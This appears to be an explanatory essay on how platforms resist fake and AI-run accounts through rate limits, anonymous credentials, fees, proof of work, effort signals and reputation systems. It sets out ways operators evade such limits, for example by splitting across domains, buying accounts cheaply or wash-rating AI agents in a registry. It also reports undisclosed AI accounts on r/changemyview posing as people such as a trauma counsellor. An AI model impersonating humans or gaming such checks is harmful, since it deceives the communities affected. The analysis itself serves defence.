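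The authentication requirement has changed what senders do. Google found that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells authentication services, so it has an interest in the result. The figure measures compliance and doesn't show that spam fell, because a spammer can authenticate a domain it owns. Authentication mainly prevents a sender from posing as someone else and gives the provider a stable name to link complaints to.

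A sender can stay below a threshold of 5,000 messages by dividing its mail among several domains. According to the email company Mailgun, Marcel Becker of Yahoo has avoided giving a number and says any organisation that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender. Leaving out the number gives senders less to exploit but makes the rule harder for an honest sender to apply.

The limit on complaints is harder to avoid by splitting mail across domains, because it is a proportion. If 1% of recipients report a sender's mail as spam, the rate stays at 1% whether the mail comes from one domain or fifty. Providers need to allow for small numbers, though, because a single spam report gives a choir that writes to 200 members a complaint rate of 0.5%.

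### Twitter's reading limits

On 1 July 2023, Elon Musk announced that unverified accounts on Twitter, now X, could read only 600 posts a day. New unverified accounts could read 300, and verified accounts, most of which belonged to paying subscribers, could read 6,000. Musk blamed automated collection of posts, including by AI companies. Later that day, Twitter raised the limits to 1,000, 500 and 10,000.

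Someone who scrolls past a post every three seconds gets through 600 in half an hour. People who reached the limit while following breaking news saw an error message instead of more posts. An operator collecting data with 1,000 new accounts could still read 300,000 posts a day under the original rule, and the accounts would have cost $100 at ten cents each. The limit may have stopped cruder collectors, but it was a much greater burden on a reader with one account than on a collector with many. It also applied only to reading, which does not influence other users, so it did nothing directly about fake posts or votes.

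### A cap on research papers

A conference can limit how many papers each named researcher submits, and researchers willing to put their name on a paper are much scarcer than email accounts. For its 2027 meeting, the Symposium on the Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, allows each author to appear on at most five submissions. Authors may use AI and must disclose substantive use, but every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the paper. STOC also requires authors to make their submissions public and record a video explaining the work.

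According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the conference adopted new rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and a flood of submissions would leave reviewers no time for proper discussion. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. That number may include withdrawn papers, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors missed the 16 November video deadline.

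Submissions doubled despite the cap of five papers per person. The cap could hardly have prevented this, since 333 people each writing five papers alone could produce 1,665. Such a cap restrains the most prolific authors, but not thousands of people who each send one or two papers.

The total doesn't show how many papers the cap prevented, because nobody knows how many would have arrived without it, and STOC introduced the rules on names, publication and videos at the same time. It also doesn't show how much of the growth came from AI, or whether the papers got worse. As a rough comparison, submissions rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences. They tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, although ICLR had limited authors to 20 papers each, and people new to the field's major conferences to one. Growth at STOC was within this range,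 so the comparison gives no clear sign that its cap worked, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

Limits on authors also affect people who have done nothing wrong. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, points out that the conference's cap on papers per author might hurt students with an active adviser. If the adviser's name is already on five papers, another student has to wait or leave the adviser off. STOC lets authors ask for exceptions, but handling such requests is much harder for a platform with a billion users than for a conference.

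### Counting without identifying anyone

A website that limits each visitor to 100 requests an hour has to recognise when the same visitor returns, and the record it keeps for that purpose can also reveal what the visitor reads. Cryptographers have developed ways to enforce the limit without such a record.

Privacy Pass, which dates from 2018, uses single-use tokens. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), from a company that protects websites against attacks, describes how it works:

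1. The user's software picks a long random number, disguises it and sends the disguised version to an issuer.
2. The issuer signs it without seeing the original number, after an organisation that knows the user has confirmed that the user is within their allowance, for example 100 tokens an hour.
3. The software removes the disguise. The signature remains valid for the original number, and the two together form a token.
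4. The user gives the token to a website, which checks the signature and makes sure that it has never seen the number before.

The website can confirm that the visitor is within the limit. Even if it combines its records with the issuer's, it cannot tell which user received that token.

Privacy Pass has three drawbacks for this use. In the most common version, issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte of extra traffic. If a user uses the same token at two sites, the sites can connect the visits. A website that detects an attack can't cancel the tokens the attacker still holds.

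Anonymous rate-limited credentials (ARC) address the first two problems by letting a holder use one credential up to *N* times. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes how the user's software computes a tag for each visit from a secret, the name of the site or other context, and a serial number. The software also proves that the serial number is within the limit without revealing the number. Only *N* serial numbers are valid, so a visit beyond the limit has to reuse one and produces a tag the site has already seen. The site can then detect the extra visit and link it to the earlier one. Cloudflare measured 1.35 milliseconds of server time to issue a credential for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens of an efficient older type.

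A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, stopped developing ARC on 22 July 2026. According to the published history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the group stopped because it could not find an attractive version that would keep visits unlinkable against a quantum computer. Patton (2026) explains in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that a quantum computer could work backwards from each tag to the sum of the user's secret and the serial number. Tags from one credential would give sums less than *N* apart, so a site that had saved old tags could sort them by user years later.

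The group's remaining candidates include Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), which do not have this weakness. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a credential that holds a hidden balance of credits. On each visit, the user proves that the balance is large enough, and the site deducts credits and returns a new credential with the remainder. The site can deduct more credits for suspicious requests, or ban an abusive visitor by not returning a credential, without learning who the visitor is. But the user must finish one request before starting the next.

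Rate-limiting nullifiers, which researchers in the Ethereum cryptocurrency community developed, enforce a limit on networks that have no central server. Each member registers a secret key *a*. For every period, such as an hour, the member's software derives a new secret slope *s* from the key, which gives the line

*y* = *a* + *sx*.

The software turns a message's text into a number *x* and publishes the point (*x*, *y*) with the message, along with a proof that the point lies on a registered member's line. Countless lines pass through one point, so one message reveals nothing about the key. A second message in the same period reveals another point on the same line, and two points are enough to find the line and therefore the key.

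Suppose the key is 7 and the slope is 3. A message with *x* = 2 reveals *y* = 13, and a second message with *x* = 5 reveals *y* = 22. Anyone can then compute the slope as (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3 and the key as 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Real systems use the same calculation with very large numbers. Once the key is public, the network can expel the member and take any deposit they made.

This punishment is severe for a mistake. Someone whose phone and laptop both send a message in the same hour would lose their membership. Anyone could also link that person's past messages to each other, because the key generates every earlier slope. Designers can allow more messages per period by replacing the line with a curve that takes more points to determine.

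All of these methods count uses of a credential, so an operator with 1,000 credentials has 1,000 quotas. According to Techzine, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify have announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which would let websites rely on many kinds of accounts that are hard to get in bulk. As Mozilla describes it, a VPN company or a shop could vouch for its account holders to other sites. To protect privacy, a site would not learn which company had vouched for a visitor. It would therefore have to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, set for the accepted company whose accounts are easiest to get. If a site trusted both a $5 subscription and a ten-cent account, an operator would buy the ten-cent accounts. The site could still adjust each visitor's allowance later according to their behaviour.

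### Whom limits hurt

People who share a network address can exhaust a limit together. If a site allows 1,000 page views an hour from each address, 2,000 students sharing one university address get an average of half a page each. VPN users have the same problem, and Mozilla says sites often block them as a result. Anonymous credentials would help, because a site could count each person separately without asking anyone to turn off their VPN.

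Heavy use is often legitimate. A newsroom may post 200 updates from one account on election night, and a volunteer who answers questions on a health forum may write more replies in a day than most members do in a year. Posting limits based on the average user's activity stop these people, while an operator with many accounts can keep each one under the limit. A limit that lets accounts save up a large unused allowance helps the newsroom on election night. The volunteer, who is busy every day, needs a higher limit or an exemption.

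People who use assistive technology can also look like machines. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) includes screen-reader users among those whose behaviour differs from the patterns that websites treat as human. Software that reads or clicks on a disabled person's behalf may act in quick bursts and exceed a limit counted over a few seconds, even if the person does less in a day than other users. Counting actions over a longer period would often solve this. If the platform offers an exemption instead, the person may have to disclose a disability to use the site normally.

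### AI agents and their users' quotas

When an AI agent books a hotel or posts a message for someone, that action has to count against some limit. Suppose a person may post 50 times a day and runs three agents. If each agent has its own quota of 50, that person can post 200 times a day, and anyone who wants a higher limit can start another agent. If the agents share their user's quota, the total stays at 50.

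Mozilla's proposal permits a user and their agent to share a rate limit. The agent could carry the user's credentials, the user would remain accountable for it, and a site would not have to give it more access than the user has. Sharing a limit also spares the site from having to detect AI. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe shoppers who browse a store themselves and then hand the checkout to an assistant. If shopper and assistant had separate quotas, the site would need to know which of them was acting at each moment.

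An agent may need more requests than a person to do the same job. Someone looking for a hotel might open five pages, while an agent might compare forty. A strict shared limit would be hardest on people who depend on agents because they cannot easily use a website themselves. A platform could reasonably apply the shared quota to posts, votes and messages, which affect other users, and allow more requests for reading, as long as its servers can handle the load.

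AI companies could also give out the quotas. In Cloudflare's version, the company that runs the agents would vouch for each of its customers and would risk losing the issuer's trust if it allowed too many tokens. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a similar system in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. They explain in the April version that a single limit for the whole AI company would not work well, because a company may have many subscribers, only a few of whom visit a particular site.

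Rate limits are easy to run when each AI company sets its own, but each company then counts only the requests made through its own service. Someone who subscribes to four AI services, each with an allowance of 100 requests an hour, can make 400 an hour. To hold that person to 100 in total, the services would have to count requests against one shared credential per person.

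## Fees, computation and effort as costly signals

A platform can require users to spend money, computation or effort to take an action, in the hope that only the participants it wants will find this worthwhile. Such spending is a costly signal. The theory goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that employers can learn something about a worker from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, because able students find it easier to finish.

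### When a price separates two groups

A signal is informative only if paying for it makes sense for one group and not for the other. Let *v* be what a message is worth to its sender and *c* what the signal costs that sender. The signal separates the groups if *v* is greater than *c* for wanted senders and less than *c* for unwanted ones. A flat fee *f* costs everyone the same, so it works only if

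value to the unwanted sender < *f* < value to the wanted sender.

In 2004, a small fee per email seemed likely to deter spammers without burdening ordinary senders. Spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, according to *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004). A one-cent fee would have been 200 times that amount, but someone emailing a friend would hardly have noticed it.

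A fee deters ordinary users more than unwanted senders when the unwanted senders value each message more. Laurie and Clayton estimate that a mortgage lead is worth $50 and that about 0.003% of spam gets a response, so each email is worth 0.15 cents to the lender. Marketing emails that people had signed up for got response rates of 0.7% to 1.6%. If AI-written letters tailored to each recipient raised the lender's response rate to 1%, each would be worth 50 cents. A 25-cent fee would then deter many people with an idle question for a stranger but still leave the lender a profit. A 60-cent fee would stop the lender too, but few ordinary people would pay it. An operator paid to influence an election may value each message even more than the lender does.

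### Postage and refundable bonds

In January 2004 Bill Gates predicted that spam would stop being a problem within two years. Campus Technology's *Pay Per Send* (2004) traces this optimism to electronic postage, which a start-up called Goodmail had patented. Spam made up 56% of email at the time. *When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) reports that some estimates had reached 80% by 2006. Email providers never adopted postage widely, so the failed forecast is little evidence about whether postage would have worked.

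AOL and Yahoo planned to sell bulk senders direct access to inboxes. Marshall Van Alstyne, who studies information systems, told BU Today that this would probably reduce fraudulent mail but increase unsolicited advertising, since legitimate advertisers can afford to pay.

Laboratory evidence supports part of the case for email postage. In two experiments reported in *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam* (Kraut, Sunder and colleagues, 2005), postage made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages they sent. Charging per message reduced email more than charging a flat fee for access. But recipients did not treat paid messages as more important, so postage did not work as a signal to them.

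In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed an "attention bond", a refundable sum that a stranger must put at risk to deliver a first message. The recipient sets the amount and, after reading the message, either keeps the money or returns it.

Loder and colleagues compared the bond, which the reader can keep or refund, with a flat tax and with an imaginary perfect filter that blocks every message its reader would rather not receive. Suppose reading a message takes five cents' worth of attention, and the message is worth two cents to the reader and 20 cents to the sender. The perfect filter blocks it because the reader would lose three cents. If the sender posts a ten-cent bond and the reader keeps it, the reader gains seven cents and the sender gains ten. A ten-cent tax would also let this message through, but the reader would lose three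 cents. The tax would also stop a message worth four cents to its sender and a dollar to its reader, but a sender confident of a refund would send that message under a bond. Loder and colleagues found that bonds outperform a perfect filter only in certain limited cases.

Bonds can also cost unwanted senders more than wanted ones. A bond of *b* that recipients keep with probability *q* costs the sender *qb* on average. Suppose the bond is 50 cents, and recipients keep it from one in twenty genuine enquirers but from nine in ten spammers. The enquirers pay an average of 2.5 cents and the spammers 45 cents. The bond can therefore deter spammers without deterring enquirers even when a spammer values each message more than an enquirer does, which a flat fee cannot do.

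This difference depends on recipients recognising messages they don't want. If an AI-written message passes for a sincere enquiry, the operator gets the bond back and can use it again. Greedy recipients can also keep bonds from people whose messages they liked. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, objects that hijacked computers may make the scheme infeasible, because a spammer could use them to risk other people's money. Bonds also don't suit votes, because a vote has no recipient to judge it.

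### Paying to join

Charging once for an account is simpler than charging for every message. The discussion site MetaFilter has long charged new members a one-time fee of $5, about 19 times the average price of passing a phone check in the United States. At $5 per account, an operator who wanted to match 300 honest voters would pay $1,500 instead of $78. But the honest voters would also have paid $1,500 in total, and an operator who never loses an account pays only once.

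On 17 October 2023, X began testing a smaller fee, requiring new users in New Zealand and the Philippines to verify a phone number and pay about $1 a year to post, like, reply or repost on the website. Those who did not pay could still read posts, watch videos and follow accounts. Elon Musk called the fee "the only way to fight bots without blocking real users", according to TechFinitive's *X introduces $1 Not A Bot fee to fight spam*. X said the fee was "not a profit driver" (Fortune, 2023). It also said that paid subscriptions had proved to be the main solution that "works at scale" (MacRumors, 2023).

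X does not appear to have published any results. In July 2026, its help page for the trial still carried a promise to share them "soon". The results would have been hard to interpret. The fee covered only new accounts on the web version, not the mobile app, as The Conversation pointed out, so a fall in spam from paying accounts might only have meant that spammers had gone elsewhere. X also introduced the phone check and the fee together, so their effects would have been hard to separate.

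In the two budgets worked out earlier, a universal $1 fee would roughly quadruple the small operator's costs. The well-funded operator would pay another $60,000 a year, about 30% more, and could probably afford it.

The fee also costs heavy users less per post. An account that posts 50 times a day makes 18,250 posts a year, so the $1 fee comes to about 0.005 cents a post, roughly what spammers charged to send an email in 2004. Someone who posts once a week pays about two cents a post. A platform that wants to restrain volume should therefore charge for posts beyond a free allowance, though an operator with several accounts would get an allowance for each.

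### Paying with computation

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that people spend computing time to send email. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle that took some work but was very easy to check, a method called proof of work.

Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently, is the best-known version. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number that looks random. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and a trial number together, changing the trial number until the hash begins with a required number of zeros. In binary, *k* zeros take about 2ᵏ attempts, so 20 zeros take about a million and each extra zero doubles the work. The recipient can check the answer with one calculation. Including the address and time prevents the sender from using one answer for many recipients.

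Laurie and Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a computer cost a spammer about $1 a day to run, and that the spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. If the price of sending spam returned to its earlier high of 0.1 cents per email, 2,000 emails a day would bring in that $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to keep a computer below 2,000 emails.

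Laurie and Clayton then considered spammers who hijack other people's computers. If spammers controlled a million of them, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each computer to 250 messages a day, or one every 346 seconds. To see whom these limits would affect, they examined a day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer hijacks a million computers |
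|---|---|---|
| Limit per computer | 2,000 emails a day | 250 emails a day |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Customers over the limit, counted by day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers over the limit, counted by hour | 5% | 13% |

The daily figure in the first column assumes that spammers' computers solve puzzles four times as fast as ordinary ones. The hourly figures are higher because many people switch on a computer, send several emails and switch it off, while a spammer's computer works all night. Laurie and Clayton concluded that no single puzzle difficulty would stop spammers without blocking too many honest senders. Clayton later argued that proof of work would only "freeze out low profit-margin spam", in a message that Horsfall (2018) quotes in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*. According to CircleID, Dwork also agreed that hijacked computers made the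 idea unusable for email.

Adam Back had a more modest use for Hashcash in mind. A valid stamp would make a filter less likely to reject a genuine message, but senders would not have to include one. An optional signal like this does little harm to people with slow computers, but it also does little to stop spam.

Liu and Camp replied to Laurie and Clayton with a scheme that varies the required computation by sender. New senders must compute for 350 seconds per message and established ones for only 10. If a filter detects spam, the sender's next 14 messages each require 350 seconds again. Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages. In the simulation, spammers averaged 349 seconds per message and honest senders 52.

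Most of those 52 seconds come from the filter's false alarms, each of which adds 340 seconds to each of 14 messages. Missed spam matters much less, because a single detection keeps the required computing time high, and even a filter that caught only 30% of spam would catch at least one of any 14 spam messages more than 99% of the time. The scheme therefore suits a filter that misses a lot of spam but rarely flags legitimate messages. It is hard on newcomers, who need 82 minutes of computing to send their first 14 messages. It also brings back the problem of detection, because an operator whose AI-written messages look legitimate needs only the shorter computing time.

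### Puzzles that get harder during an attack

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a common argument that proof of work cannot protect anything valuable. According to this argument, honest participants must use computing power in proportion to the attacker's, and must spend more than the value of what they are protecting every time someone might attack.

Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, showed that honest users can do much less work than the attacker. Their defence, Ergo, makes joining harder when accounts arrive unusually often. Each newcomer solves a puzzle whose difficulty is 1 plus the number of accounts that joined in the most recent period, which is set to the time it normally takes for about one honest newcomer to arrive.

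Suppose one honest person normally joins each minute and an attacker starts adding 100 accounts a minute. Each new account must then solve a puzzle that takes about 100 units of computation. The attacker has to do about 100 × 100 = 10,000 units a minute, while the honest newcomer does about 100, the square root of the attacker's total. Ergo also makes all members solve an easy puzzle whenever arrivals and departures add up to more than one eleventh of the membership, so keeping fake accounts takes computation too. In simulations with data from real networks, Ergo performed up to 100 times better than earlier defences.

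A well-funded operator may be able to break a condition of this guarantee. Gupta and colleagues prove that fake accounts stay below one sixth of the total if the attacker controls at most one eighteenth of the computing power available for puzzles. They say Ergo can tolerate a somewhat larger share, but an operator with specialised hardware could have far more than that. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) estimates that specialised hardware for blockchain proof of work has an advantage of about 65 million times over an honest user's processor core. Puzzles that depend on memory instead of processor speed reduce such gaps, and one design cut the difference between the fastest and slowest ordinary machines to a factor of four.

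An attacker can also make joining slow for everyone else. If one unit takes ten seconds on a cheap phone, the honest newcomer in the example waits about 17 minutes. A rush of genuine newcomers, perhaps after a site appears on television, would also raise the difficulty.

### Anubis and AI scrapers

Proof of work returned in 2025 as a defence against scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk, often to collect AI training data. Many sites installed Anubis, a free tool that makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before showing the page. Ryabitsev, an administrator of the site that hosts the Linux kernel's source code, disliked the measure but thought every other option was worse.

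In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated in August 2025 what the puzzle costs a large crawler. Solving it takes about 65,000 attempts by default and gives access to a site for a week. A small machine that Google provides for free could make about two million attempts a second. Ormandy used the project's 11,508 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of sites using Anubis, and found that the machine could get a week's access to all of them in about six minutes, at almost no cost.

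This estimate assumes that one answer per site is enough. On the forum Hacker News, a site operator called Symbiote described receiving over a million requests from more than 500,000 network addresses, and another user replied that such a scraper would need 500,000 answers for each site. That would take the small machine a little over four hours per site, or about 50,000 hours for all 11,508 sites. At an assumed price of one cent an hour, the total would be $500 a week, which is still trivial for a large AI company.

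At the same price, a puzzle would have to run for an hour on the small machine to cost a scraper even one cent, and a phone ten times slower would take ten hours to solve it. Computation is so cheap that a puzzle short enough for people to tolerate can hardly cost anyone a meaningful amount.

Anubis still excludes the simplest programs, which do not run the code that solves the puzzle. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which it stopped all the simple scrapers but none of the tools or AI agents that used a real browser. That may be worthwhile for a site struggling with simple scrapers, but it is of little use to a platform worried about AI-run accounts, because every AI agent tested got through.

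### Effort that AI made cheap

Online communities have also relied on effort as a signal. A forum may ask applicants to write about why they want to join, and an employer may ask for a letter about the job. Such writing used to show that the applicant had spent time on that particular request. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how this changed once AI could do the writing.

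Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers send employers a short written proposal and a price. Their data covered about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals on nine criteria, five about whether the worker had engaged with the specific job and four about general quality. The job-specific criteria counted double, and they set these to zero if a worker had copied at least 96% of the proposal from another proposal. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application.

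Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to write a more tailored one, although they spent an average of just under a minute and a half reading and writing. Employers valued this signal of effort. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less, when the average asking price was about $149.

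In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote proposals for paying members. Proposals written with it scored an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that workers spent more time on tended to score lower. By 2024 employers valued the same improvement in a proposal at only $14.85, and a high score no longer predicted that a hired worker would complete the job with a five-star rating. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted this, but employers could not see how long the worker had spent.

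Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. The simulation removed the signal completely, whereas in the real market tailored proposals kept more than half their measured value.

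Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used Freelancer.com data and found that letters had become less informative, but they found no evidence that overall wages or the rate of matches between employers and workers had changed. The two studies' findings on matching are easier to reconcile than those on wages, because employers could fill as many jobs as before and still choose less able people. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss of information could do more harm in markets with fewer credible alternatives to the letter. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. AI can also remove misleading information, so a good programmer who writes poor English, for example, may benefit from help with a letter.

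Effort is a useful signal to a platform only if AI cannot do the task cheaply and an operator cannot do it once and reuse the result. Membership essays, thoughtful first comments and tailored introductions no longer meet that condition. A trial task shows what an applicant can produce with AI, which may be enough for an employer, but it does not show that a forum has gained another independent member. A live conversation takes more of an operator's time if a person has to conduct it, but AI can already hold convincing text chats. STOC's requirement that authors explain their papers on video demands more personal effort, though better video generation would weaken it as a signal. Attendance at in-person events is still expensive to fake in large numbers, but few global platforms could ask it of their users.

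### People who cannot pay

Someone who earns $200 for an eight-hour day can earn a $5 joining fee in 12 minutes, while someone who earns $5 a day needs the whole day. X charged NZ$1.43 in New Zealand and ₱42.51 in the Philippines, about 85 and 75 US cents at the time, so its prices barely reflected the large income gap between the two countries. A platform could set lower prices in poorer countries, but operators would try to open their accounts there, as they already do with cheap phone numbers.

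X's trial also required a card, which excluded people without one even if they could afford the dollar. Shops could sell prepaid codes for cash. Proof of work disadvantages people with old phones, and Ormandy found the Anubis forums full of complaints from users of limited devices.

Refunds reduce the cost to honest users, but also to patient operators. If a platform returns a $5 fee after a year of good behaviour, an operator with 10,000 surviving accounts gets back its $50,000 and loses only the interest, which at 5% is $2,500. A refund also doesn't help someone who can't afford the $5 up front. A waiver does, but a platform that grants waivers to anyone who asks will grant them to operators too. It could instead let people join free with a small posting allowance, or give libraries and charities a limited number of free memberships to hand out.

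Paying by card also links an account to a name that a bank has on file, which could put a dissident at risk even if the platform never asks for the name. Single-use tokens like those of Privacy Pass partly solve this, because a user could buy one from a separate seller and spend it on the platform without linking the purchase to the account. The bank would still know that the customer had bought a token, so someone who needs to hide even that would have to pay in cash.

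## Reputation, vouching and stakes

A joining fee gives users no reason to behave well afterwards, because the money is gone whatever they do. A platform can instead make sure that each account always has something left to lose. There are three ways to do this, and people often lump them together as "trust":

- An account can earn standing through its own record, such as a seller's ratings. It loses the record if the platform bans it.
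- An existing member can lend standing to a newcomer by vouching for them. The member may lose some of their own if the newcomer misbehaves.
- A user can put up a deposit, or stake, and forfeit it for breaking the rules.

An operator therefore needs time to earn standing, a member willing to vouch for them, or money for a deposit. AI mostly makes standing cheaper to earn. If each post costs a tenth of a cent, as assumed earlier, a language model can write a hundred helpful comments for ten cents.

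### Why honest newcomers pay when names are free

Reputation deters bad behaviour only if people can't shed a bad record by opening a new account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another. After a similar hoax in a group for parents of premature babies, members agreed to prove to a coordinator that they were such parents. The suspicion put some newcomers off.

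Friedman and Resnick modelled the problem with a large group whose members meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get one point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets two points, and the cooperator loses one. When names are permanent, members can punish anyone who cheated in the last round, so everyone does better by cooperating. But if members can change names freely, a member can cheat for an extra point and come back in the next round as a newcomer.

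To remove this temptation, the model has to make members lose about a point by starting again. It does this through dues, which means that newcomers cooperate while the veterans they meet sometimes cheat them. A newcomer loses two points each time, so veterans need to cheat about half the time if few members leave each round. The veteran gains only one of those two points, so the group loses about half a point for every person who joins.

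If newcomers replace a fraction *α* of the members each round, the dues use up *α*/(2 − *α*) of what full cooperation would produce. That is 5% when a tenth of the members change each round and 14% when a quarter do, so dues burden a forum where people come with one question more than one where they stay for years. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes. Trusting newcomers until somebody cheats wouldn't work in such a group, because somebody will always have cheated already, if only by accident.

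Probation for newcomers takes many forms. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and X's Community Notes makes people rate other users' notes before they can write their own. Honest newcomers have to spend their own time getting through probation, while an operator of fake accounts can often use AI-written text instead. A long probation may therefore keep out more honest newcomers than fake accounts.

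### Standing that AI accounts earned

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Someone whose view has changed awards a "delta" to the commenter who changed it, and the commenter's total appears beside their name. In April 2025 the forum's moderators disclosed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running AI accounts there for months without telling members. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and collected more than 100 deltas. Some posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counsellor.

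Members gave those deltas because an argument had persuaded them. The score measured persuasiveness, as the forum intended, but readers could not tell from it that the counsellor did not exist. If the forum had given privileges only to accounts with many deltas, it would have promoted the AI accounts ahead of most people.

An operator can also build a good reputation honestly and then use it to carry out one attack. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) gives the example of a network whose users store backups for each other, where destroying someone's data does far more harm than storing it did good. Something similar happened to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a back door in it. The contributor responsible, who went by Jia Tan, had done useful work for more than two years and become one of the project's maintainers.

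Operators who don't want to wait for an account to age can buy an old one. An undated opinion piece in the Press Herald put the price of a verified Twitter account from 2009 at about $900 and compared this to putting up a $900 deposit with every tweet. The comparison also holds for a buyer, who would lose the account if it were banned. But the account's record reflects the seller's behaviour, and the buyer may want it for a single campaign worth more than $900.

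### Ratings in a registry for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a public registry, launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, where AI agents can list their services and customers can rate them. An agent can look up a stranger's ratings before doing business with it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the ratings on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to 13 May 2026. The registry blocks ratings from the address that owns an agent, but the owner can still rate the agent from a new address, which costs almost nothing. A rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

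Xiong and colleagues flagged raters whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. These raters wrote 41% of the ratings on Ethereum, 93% on Base and 96% on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, they also wrote 93% of the ratings that came with a claimed proof of payment (713 of 770). Their share was no lower among these ratings because the registry does not check the claimed proof.

A shared source of money does not prove a Sybil attack, since a company might fund accounts for real customers. But some groups of accounts behave in ways that are harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of them never did anything again. Without the flagged ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left.

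Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the activity may therefore be automated filler with no particular target. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money by relying on the flagged ratings.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require evidence of a real transaction. An operator could still pay its own agent and get the money back, so a verified payment proves little unless the payer is independent. The registry's designers leave users to decide whose ratings to count, but most of the tools for doing so do not exist yet.

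### Why it matters whose trust counts

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a reputation system cannot stop an operator from gaining by creating fake accounts if its scoring rule looks only at the pattern of trust between accounts and ignores which accounts they are. They call such a rule symmetric. Some asymmetric rules can prevent this gain.

A network of four accounts illustrates the difference between symmetric and asymmetric scoring. Ann trusts Ben with a strength of 5, Ben trusts Cho with 3, and Cho trusts an operator with 1. The operator then adds two fake accounts, each of which trusts the operator with 10. A symmetric rule scores each account by adding up the trust it receives. Max-flow treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the strength of trust, and scores an account by how much could flow to it from Ann. It is asymmetric because it starts from Ann.

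| Account | Trust received | With two fakes | Flow from Ann | With two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cho | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Operator | 1 | 21 | 1 | 1 |

The fakes add nothing to the flow because nobody trusts them, so nothing from Ann reaches them.

A cleverer symmetric formula would not help, because the operator could copy the whole network, with a fake Ann, Ben and Cho linked in the same way as the real ones. A symmetric formula ignores who the accounts are, so it has to give the fake Ben the same score as the real Ben. According to *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), the theorem holds even if the operator can add only one account.

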